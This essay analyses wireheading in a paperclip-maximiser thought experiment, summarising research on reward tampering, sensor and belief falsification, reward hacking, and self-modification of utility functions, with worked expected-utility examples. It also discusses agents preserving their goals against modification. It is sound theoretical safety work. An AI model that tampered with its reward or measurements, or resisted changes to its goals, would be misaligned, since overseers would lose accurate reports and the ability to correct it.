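# Wireheading and the paperclip maximiser: when would an agent edit its own measure of success?

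## The question and the parts of an agent

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. It is a common thought experiment in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, and its simple goal lets readers focus on how an agent pursues it. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum about reasoning and AI, defines the agent as scoring a future by the number of paperclips in it, multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The agent only has to prefer, of any two actions whose consequences it has worked out, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips, so it doesn't have to be all-knowing.

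Wireheading, in the broad sense, means raising a measure of success by tampering with the measurement instead of changing what it measures. Suppose the paperclip machine keeps a count of paperclips in its memory and works out that it could write "one billion" there. Would it make this edit, which would take a fraction of a second and use no steel?

Whether the machine would edit its stock count depends on which quantity it chooses its actions to maximise. If it maximises the number in the count, editing that number is the easiest way to raise it. If it maximises paperclips, the edit produces none, and a count that is wrong by a billion will probably get in the way of making more. A machine of either kind could be intelligent and single-minded, so those traits don't settle the question. To find out which quantity guides its choices, one has to examine the machine's parts.

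### The parts

The machine has sensors, such as a camera over its output tray. An observation is whatever the machine receives through its sensors at one step, so it receives images of the tray rather than the paperclips themselves. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual formal model, in which the agent and environment take turns. The agent sends an action, the environment sends back an observation, and the growing record of both is the history.

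The machine needs a world model, an internal account of how the world is and how actions change it, to connect its camera's pictures to actual paperclips. The model might contain the facts that wire fed into the press comes out as clips, that the tray holds about 400 of them, and that throwing a coat over the camera would leave all 400 where they are. A decent model also includes the machine's own instruments, as physical objects that can break or give false readings.

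The utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome or history, and the agent tries to make that number high. For the paperclip machine, the number is the count of paperclips in the predicted outcome. The function ranks possible futures, which doesn't require the machine ever to receive the number. Picturing utility as a feeling of satisfaction, or a substance that the machine collects, is therefore misleading.

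The machine then searches over plans. For each candidate it uses the model to predict what might happen, scores each possible result with the utility function, and averages the scores according to how likely the results are. That average is expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here a is an action, s is a possible outcome, P(s | a) is the probability the model gives to s if the machine does a, and U(s) is the utility of s. Say the machine can repair its old press, with a 90% chance of 10,000 clips and a 10% chance of none, or buy a second-hand one, with even chances of 16,000 and 1,000:

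EU(repair) = 0.9 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 9,000

EU(buy) = 0.5 × 16,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 8,500

So it repairs the press. It acts, a new observation comes in, the model changes to fit, and the cycle starts again.

Some agents also have a reward signal, a number they receive from outside as they act. The factory's owner might install a small program that monitors the tray and sends the machine one point per clip. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI built around such signals, the agent learns from experience which behaviour brings more reward. Unlike improving the world model, this learning changes how the agent chooses and not only what it predicts. It does not determine what the agent will aim at after training, so an agent trained by reward may not try to maximise reward.

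### Maximising a reward and maximising an outcome

Formally, a reward maximiser is a special case of a utility maximiser. Everitt and colleagues get it by setting the utility of a history equal to the last reward received. The special case behaves very differently, though, and Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, show why by writing down the two rules for a single choice. Their utility agent picks the action with the highest Σ B(s | a) u(s), which is the formula above with B for the agent's beliefs. Their reward agent picks the action with the highest

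Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r

where r is the reward the agent observes. The utility agent predicts what the world will be like and scores that. The reward agent also predicts what the world will be like, but then predicts what number it would receive in such a world, and scores the number. The world counts only as a cause of the number.

Their running example is a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose it expects to win 80% of its games and lose the rest. Honest play is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in expected reward. If the program can alter its reward sensor to always report 1, and is sure the change will work, the change is worth 1. A utility agent that assigns 1 to winning positions on the board and −1 to losing ones gains nothing from the same change, because it doesn't move the pieces. Everitt and Hutter add that the reward scheme works well enough for a moderately intelligent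 program, which will just try to win, but becomes a problem once the program is intelligent enough to realise that it can modify the sensor.

They compare this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives whoever enters it the most pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. A reward agent would enter the machine, but a utility agent wouldn't.

The main reason to build the reward agent anyway is that it is easy. The designer gives reward in proportion to how satisfied they are and never has to say exactly what they want. By contrast, someone has to write a utility function over outcomes in terms that fit the agent's internal representation of the world, and if that representation is a neural network, the designer may be unable to read it.

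A goal about the world is a utility function that scores the predicted state of things outside the agent, such as the number of paperclips. A goal about the estimate scores what the agent will later believe or compute, such as the paperclip count in its memory. A programmer could easily write one while meaning the other. In ordinary operation both goals lead to the same actions, because the machine gets a high count tomorrow by making clips today. They lead to different actions when the machine can raise the count without making clips.

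### Where a shortcut could be made

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) lists six places where an agent that is physically part of its environment could interfere with itself. The table applies them to the paperclip machine and adds the machine's goal as a seventh.

| Place | What the machine would do | What the change would raise |
|---|---|---|
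| Observation | Tape a photograph of a full tray in front of the camera | Any score that depends on what the machine sees |
| Process that produces observations | Reprogram the camera to output full trays | The same |
| Reward signal | Overwrite the points on their way in | Reward |
| Reward rule | Change the owner's program to send the maximum every time | Reward |
| Belief | Write "one billion" into the count | Any score that depends on the machine's estimate |
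| Way of updating beliefs | Treat every observation as evidence of paperclips | The same |
| Goal | Replace the utility function with one that always returns the maximum | The score that the new function will give |

An agent may have access to one of these places but no reason to tamper with it. Majha and colleagues draw the agent as a diagram of causes and effects, and argue that it has a reason to tamper only with things that affect what it maximises. The agent gains by covering its camera if its reward depends on what it observes, but not if the reward depends directly on the state of the world. In their example, a cleaning robot loses points for seeing dirt, so it does best to close its eyes.

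One could instead base the reward on the robot's beliefs about the room. Closing its eyes would no longer help, since a robot that forms beliefs sensibly doesn't conclude from darkness that the dirt has gone. But the robot now has a reason to edit its beliefs. If it can inspect its own memory, it could find the address that holds its estimate of the mess and write in whichever belief gives the most reward. Majha and colleagues say it is unclear whether updating beliefs by the laws of probability would rule this out. I don't think the updating rule could help much once something else has overwritten its result.

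The last row of the table is a case of self-modification, an action that changes the agent's own goal, beliefs or way of choosing. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with another chess program, which plays through a text interface. The program discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1 by typing a certain command instead of a move. Whether the program has any reason to type the command depends on whether the old or the new utility function scores the result.

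### The word "wireheading"

AISafety.info's introductory article *what is wireheading* traces the term to experiments in which rats had electrodes in their brains. Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020) credits Larry Niven's novels, in which addicts run current into their pleasure centres until they starve. The two accounts are compatible, since the experiments came first and the fiction supplied the name.

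Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, observes that the analogy between wireheading in rats and in machines is precise for an agent with a reward signal, because the agent's action increases its own reward, as the rat's did. An agent without a reward signal has no reward to increase in this way. For these agents, Hibbard takes the natural extension to be the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it.

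Researchers have extended the term "wireheading" in conflicting ways. Everitt and colleagues use it only for an agent that subverts the evidence or reward coming from its environment, which they say is not a form of self-modification. They therefore call what their chess program with the bug does "hedonistic" self-modification, not wireheading. Majha and colleagues also include corruption of the agent's internal structure, such as editing a belief in memory.

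Stuart Armstrong, in *Defining AI wireheading*, tried to find what the clear examples have in common. He imagines an AI with the task of raising air pressure. It wireheads if it rewrites its internal reward counter, threatens the people who decide its reward, or builds a small dome around every barometer and pumps in air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would also raise the pressure, and would be a disaster, but Armstrong doesn't think it is wireheading. He defines wireheading as manipulating a narrow measurement channel, which then stops measuring the intended goal, instead of moving towards that goal. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than the thing it measures, as a barometer is compared with the atmosphere. The carbon dioxide plan doesn't meet this definition because it acts on the whole atmosphere.

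I think this captures the examples well, but it sets no threshold for "narrow". Armstrong accepts this, and describes the domes growing until they merge into one dome around the planet, so that a clear case of wireheading gradually becomes a clear case of something else. A reader replied under the post that the series is artificial, because no reasonably simple utility function would lead an agent to build the medium-sized domes. That may be true of agents, but it doesn't show where the term "wireheading" stops applying.

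Under Armstrong's definition, whether an agent is wireheading also depends on what somebody intended. If the builder wanted only a high reading, an agent that seizes the barometers has done its job. Similarly, a paperclip machine whose actual goal is a high count makes no mistake by its own standard when it changes the count to a billion, but it is wireheading by the standard of the person who wanted paperclips.

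Leo Gao, in *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, prefers to distinguish four behaviours. In specification gaming, or reward hacking, the agent arranges the world so that its reward function gives a high value in a way the designers didn't intend. In input tampering, it feeds the reward function false inputs, for instance by interfering with a sensor. In reward function tampering, it changes the function itself. Gao uses "wireheading" only for direct tampering with the reward signal that enters the learning algorithm, such as setting the register where the reward is stored. He remarks that an agent that games its specification cares about the real world in the wrong way, while an agent that does any of the other three doesn't care about it.

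The distinction is clear in theory, but usage hasn't followed it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents that earned reward by relieving artificial needs, and gave them an action that reset the needs directly. He calls using this action wireheading, but in the same paragraph classes it as tampering with the reward function's input, which Gao lists separately from wireheading. Metoyer does distinguish wireheading from "farming", his word for an agent that drops a key and picks it up again because each pick-up earns reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as the part of reward hacking that involves tampering with the observation channel. Its practical reason for separating wireheading from the rest is that a better-written reward can fix ordinary reward hacking but not tampering, which requires a design in which the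 agent has no control over its reward.

From here on, "wireheading" has its broad sense, because the paperclip puzzle is the same whether the machine interferes with its camera, its reward, its goal or its count. Reward tampering means changing how reward is computed or delivered instead of doing the task the reward was meant for. Reward hacking means scoring well by any unintended route, including exploiting flaws in a reward rule that the agent leaves unchanged. The standard example of reward hacking without tampering is a program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which steered in circles and repeatedly hit the same targets instead of finishing the course. Armstrong doubts that this was wireheading either, because circling and hitting targets was roughly what a player was supposed to do, though he would be more willing to use the word if the same trick ran up the score in a richer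 game such as SimCity.

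## Editing the model: more paperclips or a higher count

Suppose the paperclip machine begins a shift with an empty tray and a count of zero in its memory. The entry in its world model for the hardness of the current batch of wire has become unreadable, and the machine knows this. The press has one setting for hard wire and another for soft. The right setting produces 120 clips in a full shift and the wrong one produces 80. Without the entry, the model assigns each setting a 50% chance of being right.

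The machine can do one of three things:

- Build. It picks a setting and starts the press. It expects 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 80 = 100 clips.
- Repair. It spends a twelfth of the shift testing the wire, corrects the entry, and runs the press on the right setting for the rest of the time. It expects 11/12 × 120 = 110 clips.
- Falsify. It writes 1,000,000 into its count. To keep the camera from correcting the number, it has to shut down the whole line, so it makes no clips.

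Let N be the number of clips in the tray at the end of the shift, and M the count in the machine's memory at that time. A goal about the world and a goal about the estimate then give these two scores:

V_world(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × N(s)

V_estimate(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × M(s)

Both agents use the same model P to predict the outcome of each action. They differ only in which part of the predicted outcome they evaluate.

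| Action | Score under the goal about the world (clips in the tray) | Score under the goal about the estimate (count in memory) |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | 100 |
| Repair | 110 | 110 |
| Falsify | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The machine that scores clips repairs its model, and the machine that scores the count falsifies it.

Both machines predict that falsifying the count would leave an empty tray and a memory cell that reads 1,000,000. After the edit, a machine that consulted its count would believe it had a million paperclips and would probably rate the edit as the best decision it ever made. But that later opinion doesn't affect the choice, because the machine chooses before the edit, using an intact model that predicts a false belief and no paperclips.

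Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry on how goals relate to intelligence, points out that if aliens offered people a million dollars per paperclip, people could work out how to make lots of them without special difficulty. Someone who took the offer would earn nothing by convincing themselves that they had made a paperclip.

A machine with a goal about the world even has a reason to protect its count. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a software bug will falsify the count during the shift, resulting in 110 fewer clips. The machine would give up as much as 1.1 clips' worth of working time to prevent it.

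The repair matters for a similar reason. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that a learned model is always an approximation, because the agent has a limited history and limited computing power, and that errors in the model cause errors in any utility computed from it. It concludes that the agent should keep updating the model as its history and resources grow. The paperclip machine doesn't need a separate desire for truth to do this. It tests the wire because the test is worth ten clips. It would not spend the same twelfth of a shift measuring the dust on the windowsill, because that would reduce its output from 100 clips to about 92.

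### When the two goals agree

Subtracting one score from the other gives

V_estimate(a) − V_world(a) = E[M − N | a]

where E stands for the average that the present model predicts. The right-hand side is the expected error of the future count. If the error is the same for every action, for instance because the camera always counts five clips too many, the two goals still rank the actions identically. They disagree about a pair of actions only when one action adds more error to the count than it costs in clips. Falsifying adds an error of a million and costs 110 clips compared with repairing.

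For a machine that updates its beliefs honestly, the expected error is zero. This follows from a standard result in probability, the law of iterated expectations:

E[ E[N | H′] | H, a ] = E[N | H, a]

Here H is everything the machine knows now, and H′ is everything it will know later, including H and the action it took. The inner expectation on the left is the machine's future estimate. Under this law, the average of the future estimate, as predicted today, equals today's estimate. The machine may well expect its estimate to change, but it can't expect it to rise or fall on average, because if it did, it would already have moved today's estimate that way.

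For example, the machine builds on one of the two settings and looks at the tray through a dirty lens halfway through the shift. The tray has a 0.8 probability of looking well filled if the setting is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. If the tray looks well filled, the machine becomes 80% confident that the setting is right, and its estimate of the final number is 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 80 = 112. If the tray looks thinly filled, the estimate is 0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 80 = 88. The two views are equally likely beforehand, so the average future estimate is 100, the same as before the machine looked.

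The machine can't raise this average by choosing when to look. If it stops after a well-filled view but looks again after a thin one, the average after the thin view is 88 and the second look doesn't change that, so the whole procedure still averages 100.

The repair does raise the expected count from 100 to 110, which is consistent with the law. If the machine had to keep the setting it had already picked, learning the hardness of the wire would move its estimate to 120 or 80 with equal probability, so the average would stay at 100. The gain comes from switching to the better setting after the test. The machine actually makes more clips, so the gain counts under both goals.

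So as long as the machine updates its model without corrupting it, the two goals lead to the same actions. An engineer could watch the machine for years without learning which goal it has, if it never gets an opportunity to corrupt its updating. Good behaviour in a factory where the machine cannot access its memory is therefore weak evidence about what it would do with access.

The agreement has one exception that involves no corruption, because the law concerns averages. Suppose a machine scores 1 if its estimate at the end of the shift is above 110 clips and 0 otherwise, and the halfway look is its only evidence. Without the look, the estimate stays at 100 and the score is 0. With the look, the estimate reaches 112 half the time, so the expected score is 0.5. This machine would give something up for a look that does nothing for production. A machine that scores 1 if there are actually more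 than 110 clips has a 50% chance of scoring 1 whether or not it looks. The two machines agree again if the first one instead estimates the probability that there are more than 110 clips and scores the average of that estimate.

### Forging the camera

A machine whose goal is a high estimate could tape a photograph of a well-filled tray to the camera before the halfway look, which would be less drastic than overwriting its memory.

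The photograph achieves nothing for a machine that remembers putting it there. The machine will see a well-filled tray whether the setting is right or wrong, so the view tells it nothing about the setting, the odds stay even and the estimate stays at 100. If the machine also deletes its memory of the photograph, it will interpret the picture in the usual way and arrive at 112. The extra 12 clips in the estimate come entirely from the deletion. An agent that scores its estimate, unlike one that scores what it sees, must therefore alter its memory or the way it draws conclusions to inflate its score. Once it can do that, it doesn't need the photograph and can simply set the estimate to a million.

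Everitt and Hutter use a condition of the same form for an agent that learns its utility function from rewards. If C(u) is the agent's present belief that u is the true utility function, and B is its prediction of the reward r in a state s, they require that

C(u) = Σᵣ B(r | s) C(u | s, r)

The belief the agent expects to hold after seeing the reward has to equal the belief it holds now. For example, deciding to look in a fridge shouldn't change anyone's belief about whether there is milk inside, though seeing milk should. A self-deluding action is like looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

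Their numerical example shows what happens when an agent's updating ignores the possibility that it has tampered with its own reward. A chess program gives probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth 1. Its expected value for losing is therefore −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3. A neutral position is worth 0 under both hypotheses, so the program should avoid losing. But the program treats any reward it receives as genuine evidence about its goal. If it loses deliberately and fixes its reward sensor at 1, its updating rule will make it certain that losing is good, so it values this plan at 1. Its expected belief that losing is good has risen from 1/3 to 1 before it has observed anything, which correct updating would rule out.

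In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues examine the same contrast in a small grid world where an agent is meant to push diamonds to a goal area. The agent sees only four tiles at a time and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. Certain tiles let it add a fake diamond to its view, which stays there as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four tiles of its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

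Their remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the grid. The agent starts with clear vision, so it can learn where the diamonds are. It may also regain clear vision later, because trying to add a fifth fake removes all the fakes. Keeping track of the real diamonds behind the pictures therefore helps a model predict future observations. The reward can then be calculated from where the agent believes the real diamonds are.

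Such an agent could still have the cleaning robot's reason to edit its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by using the agent's current predictive model to produce every belief state the agent scores, including future ones. For the paperclip machine, this means scoring the estimate that today's model would produce given everything that will have happened. If the machine overwrote its count and shut down the line, today's model would estimate that the tray is empty, so falsifying scores 0 again. By the law of iterated expectations, this kind of goal about the estimate ranks the three actions exactly as the goal about the world does.

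The remedy requires the reward rule to interpret the belief states correctly. Otherwise, the agent may do well by getting into states that the rule misreads. Changing the model can also change what a belief state means. One model may store 90% confidence in some fact as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and its successor may store the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9), so an unchanged reward rule would start to encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to keep its old model, and in the paperclip factory that could mean refusing a repair worth ten clips. To avoid this problem, Everitt and colleagues describe either updating the reward rule along with the model, or building the agent to plan as if its future actions would still follow the current one.

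### The objection that an agent has only its model

The calculation with three actions depends on the machine predicting the tray and the count separately. A critic can object that an agent has no direct access to the tray, just a model of it. "More paperclips" can then only mean "more paperclips according to the model", and editing the model would satisfy that goal as well as bending wire would.

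The commenter Dmytry argued along these lines in 2012 under *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong post that asked for arguments that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Another commenter, cousin_it, had offered the example of a purely mechanical paperclip maximiser. Dmytry answered that such a machine has senses but no built-in way to count real paperclips. It could put one clip in a mirrored box and declare the number infinite, or it could edit its own code to the same effect. He wrote that people building practical AI define goals on internal representations, and that for such a system "wireheading is a valid solution to the goal". Its designers may dislike that solution, but the agent needs a reason of its own to reject it.

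In reply, cousin_it pointed to an earlier post, *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*, which sets out a design for a paperclip maximiser in the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and some patterns in it can work as computers. In the design, a computer inside the grid holds a description of the whole grid, including itself. It can output a single number, which controls a pair of guns that fire gliders. Gliders are small patterns that travel across the grid and can build things when they collide. The computer searches for a number that it can prove will lead to the most copies of a small stable block, which stands in for the paperclip, then outputs that number and halts.

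The computer in this design has no sensors, but according to the post, it would build some if its goal required them. For instance, if it had to move an unknown pattern 100 cells to the right, it might build a slow-moving device that detects the pattern by touch. It would also take itself apart for materials if they were scarce. The program does not refer to the computer's own future satisfaction.

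Dmytry then proposed a way for this computer to cheat. It could prove that a glider fired in a certain direction would come back, strike the part of the computer that stores the goal, and make the stored condition true. According to cousin_it, this wouldn't count as a solution because the program is looking for a number that satisfies a certain equation. A number whose output would cause a glider to change the equation doesn't satisfy the original one, so the program skips it and tries the next.

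Vladimir Nesov, a third commenter, made the point in terms of the machine's map of the world, which shows events outside the machine as well as what happens to the machine and to the map itself. A paperclip and the machine's record of it are separate items on the map, as they are in the world, so a goal can refer to one without the other.

The two scoring rules look like this as lines of code:

    score_world(a)    = predict(a).tray.clips
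    score_estimate(a) = predict(a).machine.memory.count

Dmytry was right that both lines run inside the machine and read a representation. The same is true of every agent, including people. But where the scoring happens doesn't determine what the machine scores, and the objection confuses the two. A hiker planning a walk does all her measuring on a paper map, but she doesn't expect to get home sooner by redrawing her house nearer to the car park, because she wants a short walk and is only using the map to find one.

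Everitt and Hutter prove a simple version of this. They divide the agent's representation of a state into an inner part, such as the position on a chessboard, and a part that records any distortion of the agent's sensors. If the utility function depends only on the inner part, the distortion does not affect expected utility, and the agent has no incentive to delude itself. A utility function that depends on the distorted reward is also a function of the state, but it makes the agent a reward maximiser again. Defining utility on states of the world therefore does not guarantee that an agent won't wirehead, because its sensors and memory are part of the world too.

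Dmytry made a better argument further down the thread, asking whether the machine could tell apart two situations that produce the same state of its map. He said that a vast number of worlds without many paperclips would look, on the map, like the world full of them. This is true of any model that leaves things out. If the machine's model doesn't distinguish steel clips from painted plastic ones, the machine will produce plastic ones. But that is a failure to define paperclips. It gives the machine no reason to edit its count, since the model does distinguish a full tray from an empty tray with a high number in memory. The mirrored box fails for the same reason, because a model that includes mirrors predicts one clip. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) addresses the separate problem of how to attach a goal to real paperclips.

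The Game of Life machine is also a very special case. The commenter Eugine_Nier accepted the mathematics but objected that the machine starts with a completely accurate model of its world and searches it extremely inefficiently. The machine also acts only once, after it has finished thinking, so its action can't interfere with the scoring. Under the earlier post, Nesov had similarly objected that the design assumes nothing disturbs the calculation, which amounts to forbidding brain surgery. The post's author replied that the single action could be to build a better-protected successor with the same utility function. Nesov answered that each successor might be slightly worse than intended, and that over a trillion steps the errors could add up to disaster. The author agreed that this was a harder problem and said he didn't yet know how to approach it.

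By the end of the 2012 exchange, the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Dmytry wrote that he had never claimed it was literally impossible to build a narrow machine that tiles the grid with blocks. He doubted that anyone would get such behaviour from a general, self-improving system without doing an enormous amount of the work by hand. cousin_it had asked for a strong argument that every real AI would wirehead before it could hurt anyone, but he did not get one. The example of the grid-tiling machine refutes the claim that a maximiser must wirehead, but we can infer little from it about how often the systems people actually build would have goals of the right kind.

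### Wishful thinking

A more careful form of the objection is that a machine that learns has to revise the model its utility depends on. If the machine also chooses the revisions, it might drift towards whichever revision shows the most paperclips.

Whether this happens depends on how the machine chooses a revision. At the start of the shift, the entry is unreadable and the two settings are equally likely to be right. Suppose the machine could adopt a new updating rule that makes it believe whatever implies more clips when the evidence is evenly balanced. It would then pick a setting, become convinced that it had picked correctly, and expect 120 clips, so it would see no point in testing the wire.

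A machine with a goal about the world can use its present model to predict the effects of the optimistic rule before adopting it. With that rule, it would skip the test and make 100 clips on average, while with its current rule it would do the test and make 110. It therefore rejects the optimistic rule. Similarly, it has no reason to cut off a source of bad news. If a distant warehouse reports that its clips have been destroyed, blocking its reports would not bring the clips back and would hide the need to replace them.

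This defence assumes that the machine uses its present model to evaluate a revision before making it, but a programmer could build a machine that doesn't. If the routine that repairs the model tries out different entries and keeps the one with the highest predicted utility, the model will become too optimistic without the planner ever having chosen to change it. The planner may then rely on a false model even if its goal is correctly defined in terms of the world. To prevent this, the routine has to select entries based on evidence rather than utility, though the machine can still use utility to decide which parts of the world to investigate.

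The same kind of argument applies when the edit changes the machine's goal instead of its beliefs, but the theorems about goals need their own conditions.

### The cube maximiser

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recently argued that a maximiser would refuse the shortcut. Their argument appears in *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies their book on the dangers of advanced AI. They imagine an AI whose only objective is to make as many tiny titanium cubes as it can. They report that many people feel such an AI must be making a mistake, because if it really understood what happiness is like, it would choose to be happy instead.

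Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AI correctly works out that a feeling of happiness is not a cube, and that changing itself to pursue happiness would not lead to more cubes. They add that it isn't pursuing the fulfilment of "a variable and manipulable goal" that it could swap for an easier one. Even if it understands itself completely and is free to modify itself, it will make only the modifications that lead to more cubes. In terms of the three actions, it would repair its model of titanium and leave its cube count alone.

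This follows from how Yudkowsky and Soares describe the AI. They stipulate that its goal is about cubes, and an AI with that goal refuses because refusing leads to more cubes. A critic who thinks that real AI systems will care about a reward or an internal score can accept every step of the argument and still deny that the cube maximiser resembles anything people will build. Yudkowsky and Soares do relax the assumption that the AI wants only cubes. They allow it many complicated preferences that a few stars' worth of energy would satisfy, and suppose that it uses everything left over for cubes. That doesn't affect the argument, because these other preferences aren't about an internal score either.

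Brian Tomasik, an essayist on reducing suffering, makes the weaker claim that agents may naturally avoid wireheading in many cases. They may be too stupid to know how, or clever enough to realise that it would make their goals less satisfied, judged by their current beliefs and values. He calls the argument speculative and says experience with real AIs may prove it wrong. His caution is reasonable, because the argument covers only agents whose current values concern something other than the score.

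A goal that mixes the two is less safe than it may look. Suppose a programmer intends the machine to value clips, but the finished utility function also gives a small weight w to the count in memory:

U = (1 − w) × N + w × M

Repairing is worth 110 whatever the weight w is, because the tray and the count agree. Falsifying is worth 1,000,000 × w. The machine will falsify its count if w is more than 0.00011, or about one part in 9,000. Even with 99.9% of the weight on real paperclips, it would still shut down the line.

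The tiny weight has such a large effect because the machine can write in as large a number as it likes. Everitt and Hutter prove that if tampering can change the utility of a state by no more than some amount ε, it can't change any action's expected utility by more than ε either. If the memory cell could hold no number above 1,000, falsifying would be worth at most 1,000 × w, and the machine would prefer repairing until the count made up 11% of its goal.

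## Rewriting the goal: which utility function judges the change

A machine whose utility function counts only the clips in the tray gains nothing from a false count, but it might still be able to replace the utility function. The simplest replacement is "return 1", which gives every outcome the highest possible utility. After the change, an empty tray would score as well as a full one.

The best-known argument that a maximiser would leave its goal alone comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). The paper describes tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless their designers counteract them, including a tendency to protect their utility functions from modification.

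*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), an edited transcript, explains the reasoning. When a system changes its own software, the change affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm would keep helping it, but a slight accidental change to its goals would make it behave badly, by its present standard, for just as long. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. A book-loving agent that foresees this will protect its goal, because the way to get the most utility is "to maximize your utility, not some other utility". It will also want to write its goal down explicitly, so that its future versions know what their own modifications should serve.

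Omohundro lists three unusual cases in which a system would want to change its utility function, all of which arise because the function is physically stored. The function might refer to itself, for instance by scoring the total time for which the agent's stored function has the value zero. It might take up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it expects never to use. Or an agent in a conflict might add a preference for revenge to its function and show the result to its opponent to deter an attack. He credits the revenge case, the most important of the three, to Carl Shulman.

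Omohundro also discusses a chess robot whose goal is a high number in its internal register of wins, so it increments the register instead of playing. This robot hasn't changed its goal. It would resist a new utility function as firmly as a robot whose goal was winning games, so the tendency to preserve goals protects bad goals as well as good ones.

### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the argument into a short proof. A policy is a rule that picks an action after any history. Hibbard's agent can modify itself, so its policy picks two things at each step: an action, and the policy that will take over afterwards. The value of a policy π after a history h is

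v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × v(π′, ha′)

Here a′ is the action that π picks, and π′ is the policy it selects to act next. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The agent values the situation after the action by averaging over the observations that might follow. The best policy, π*, always picks the combination of action and next policy with the highest value.

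According to Hibbard's Proposition 4, π* always picks itself as its successor. Another policy could be a better successor only if it were worth more than π* after at least one possible next observation. But π* picks the most valuable combination of action and successor after every observation, so no policy can be worth more.

The proof assumes a constant discount factor, an environment that can neither read nor write the agent's program, and an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Its formula also builds in Omohundro's main idea by using the same u at every step, whichever policy the agent is following. A new utility function can therefore change what the agent does but not how the formula scores it.

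Hibbard argues that the agent can still improve its predictions, although Proposition 4 might seem to imply otherwise. The agent can't use its current prediction model to judge a better one, so it has to check which model fits its history, and Hibbard's framework already includes this kind of learning. Everitt and colleagues similarly argue that standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning don't modify their policies in the relevant sense. Their behaviour changes with experience, but a single fixed rule determines how they respond to every possible history.

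### Three ways to value an edit

Everitt and colleagues asked when goal preservation would fail. In their model, with each action the agent does something in the world and chooses the utility function or policy it will have at the next step. It can make any such change at any time. They deliberately exaggerated this ability, because an agent that doesn't modify itself when it is always able to will also refrain when it has fewer opportunities.

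They then compare three ways of calculating the value Q of an action. Let u₀ be the utility function the agent has now, uₖ the one it will have after k more steps, and hₖ the history of the world by then. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the sums run over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Hedonistic: Q(a) = E_same[ Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ × uₖ(hₖ) ]

Ignorant: Q(a) = E_same[ Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ × u₀(hₖ) ]

Realistic: Q(a) = E_real[ Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ × u₀(hₖ) ]

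E_same is the average over futures in which the agent keeps using its present policy to choose actions, whatever edits it has made. E_real is the average over futures in which the edits take effect and the edited agent chooses the later actions.

A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function but overlooks that editing the function will change how it acts. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it foresees how the edit will change its behaviour.

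Everitt and colleagues think that designers who neglect self-modification will probably build one of the two faulty kinds of agent, hedonistic or ignorant. A programmer could write a hedonistic agent by accident. If the planning code reads the utility function from its usual place in memory at each predicted moment, it will use whatever function the predicted edit has put there. To avoid this, the code needs to keep using the function that was there when planning began.

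Their chess program, which can type a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1", shows the difference. Its present utility function is the reward it last received, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. Everitt and colleagues give no figures, so suppose honest play averages 0.5 per step and the discount factor is 0.9. Honest play is then worth

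0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5

The hedonistic program predicts that "return 1" will award it 1 at every step, so it values the edit at 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 and types the command.

The ignorant program expects to play chess after the edit exactly as it did before. If it can make the edit and a good move in the same step, as the formal model allows, it values the edit at 5, the same as honest play. If typing the command uses up a turn that would have earned 0.5, the lost turn lowers that value to 4.5, so the program prefers to play on.

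The realistic program predicts that after the edit it would get full utility from any move and would have no reason to play well. If the edited program averages 0.05 per step by the present utility function, the edit is worth 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5, so the program keeps playing chess.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to choose later actions | Value of the edit | Value of honest play |
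|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in place at each future step | Present policy | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | Present one | Present policy | 5 (4.5 if it costs a turn) | 5 |
| Realistic | Present one | Edited policy | 0.5 | 5 |

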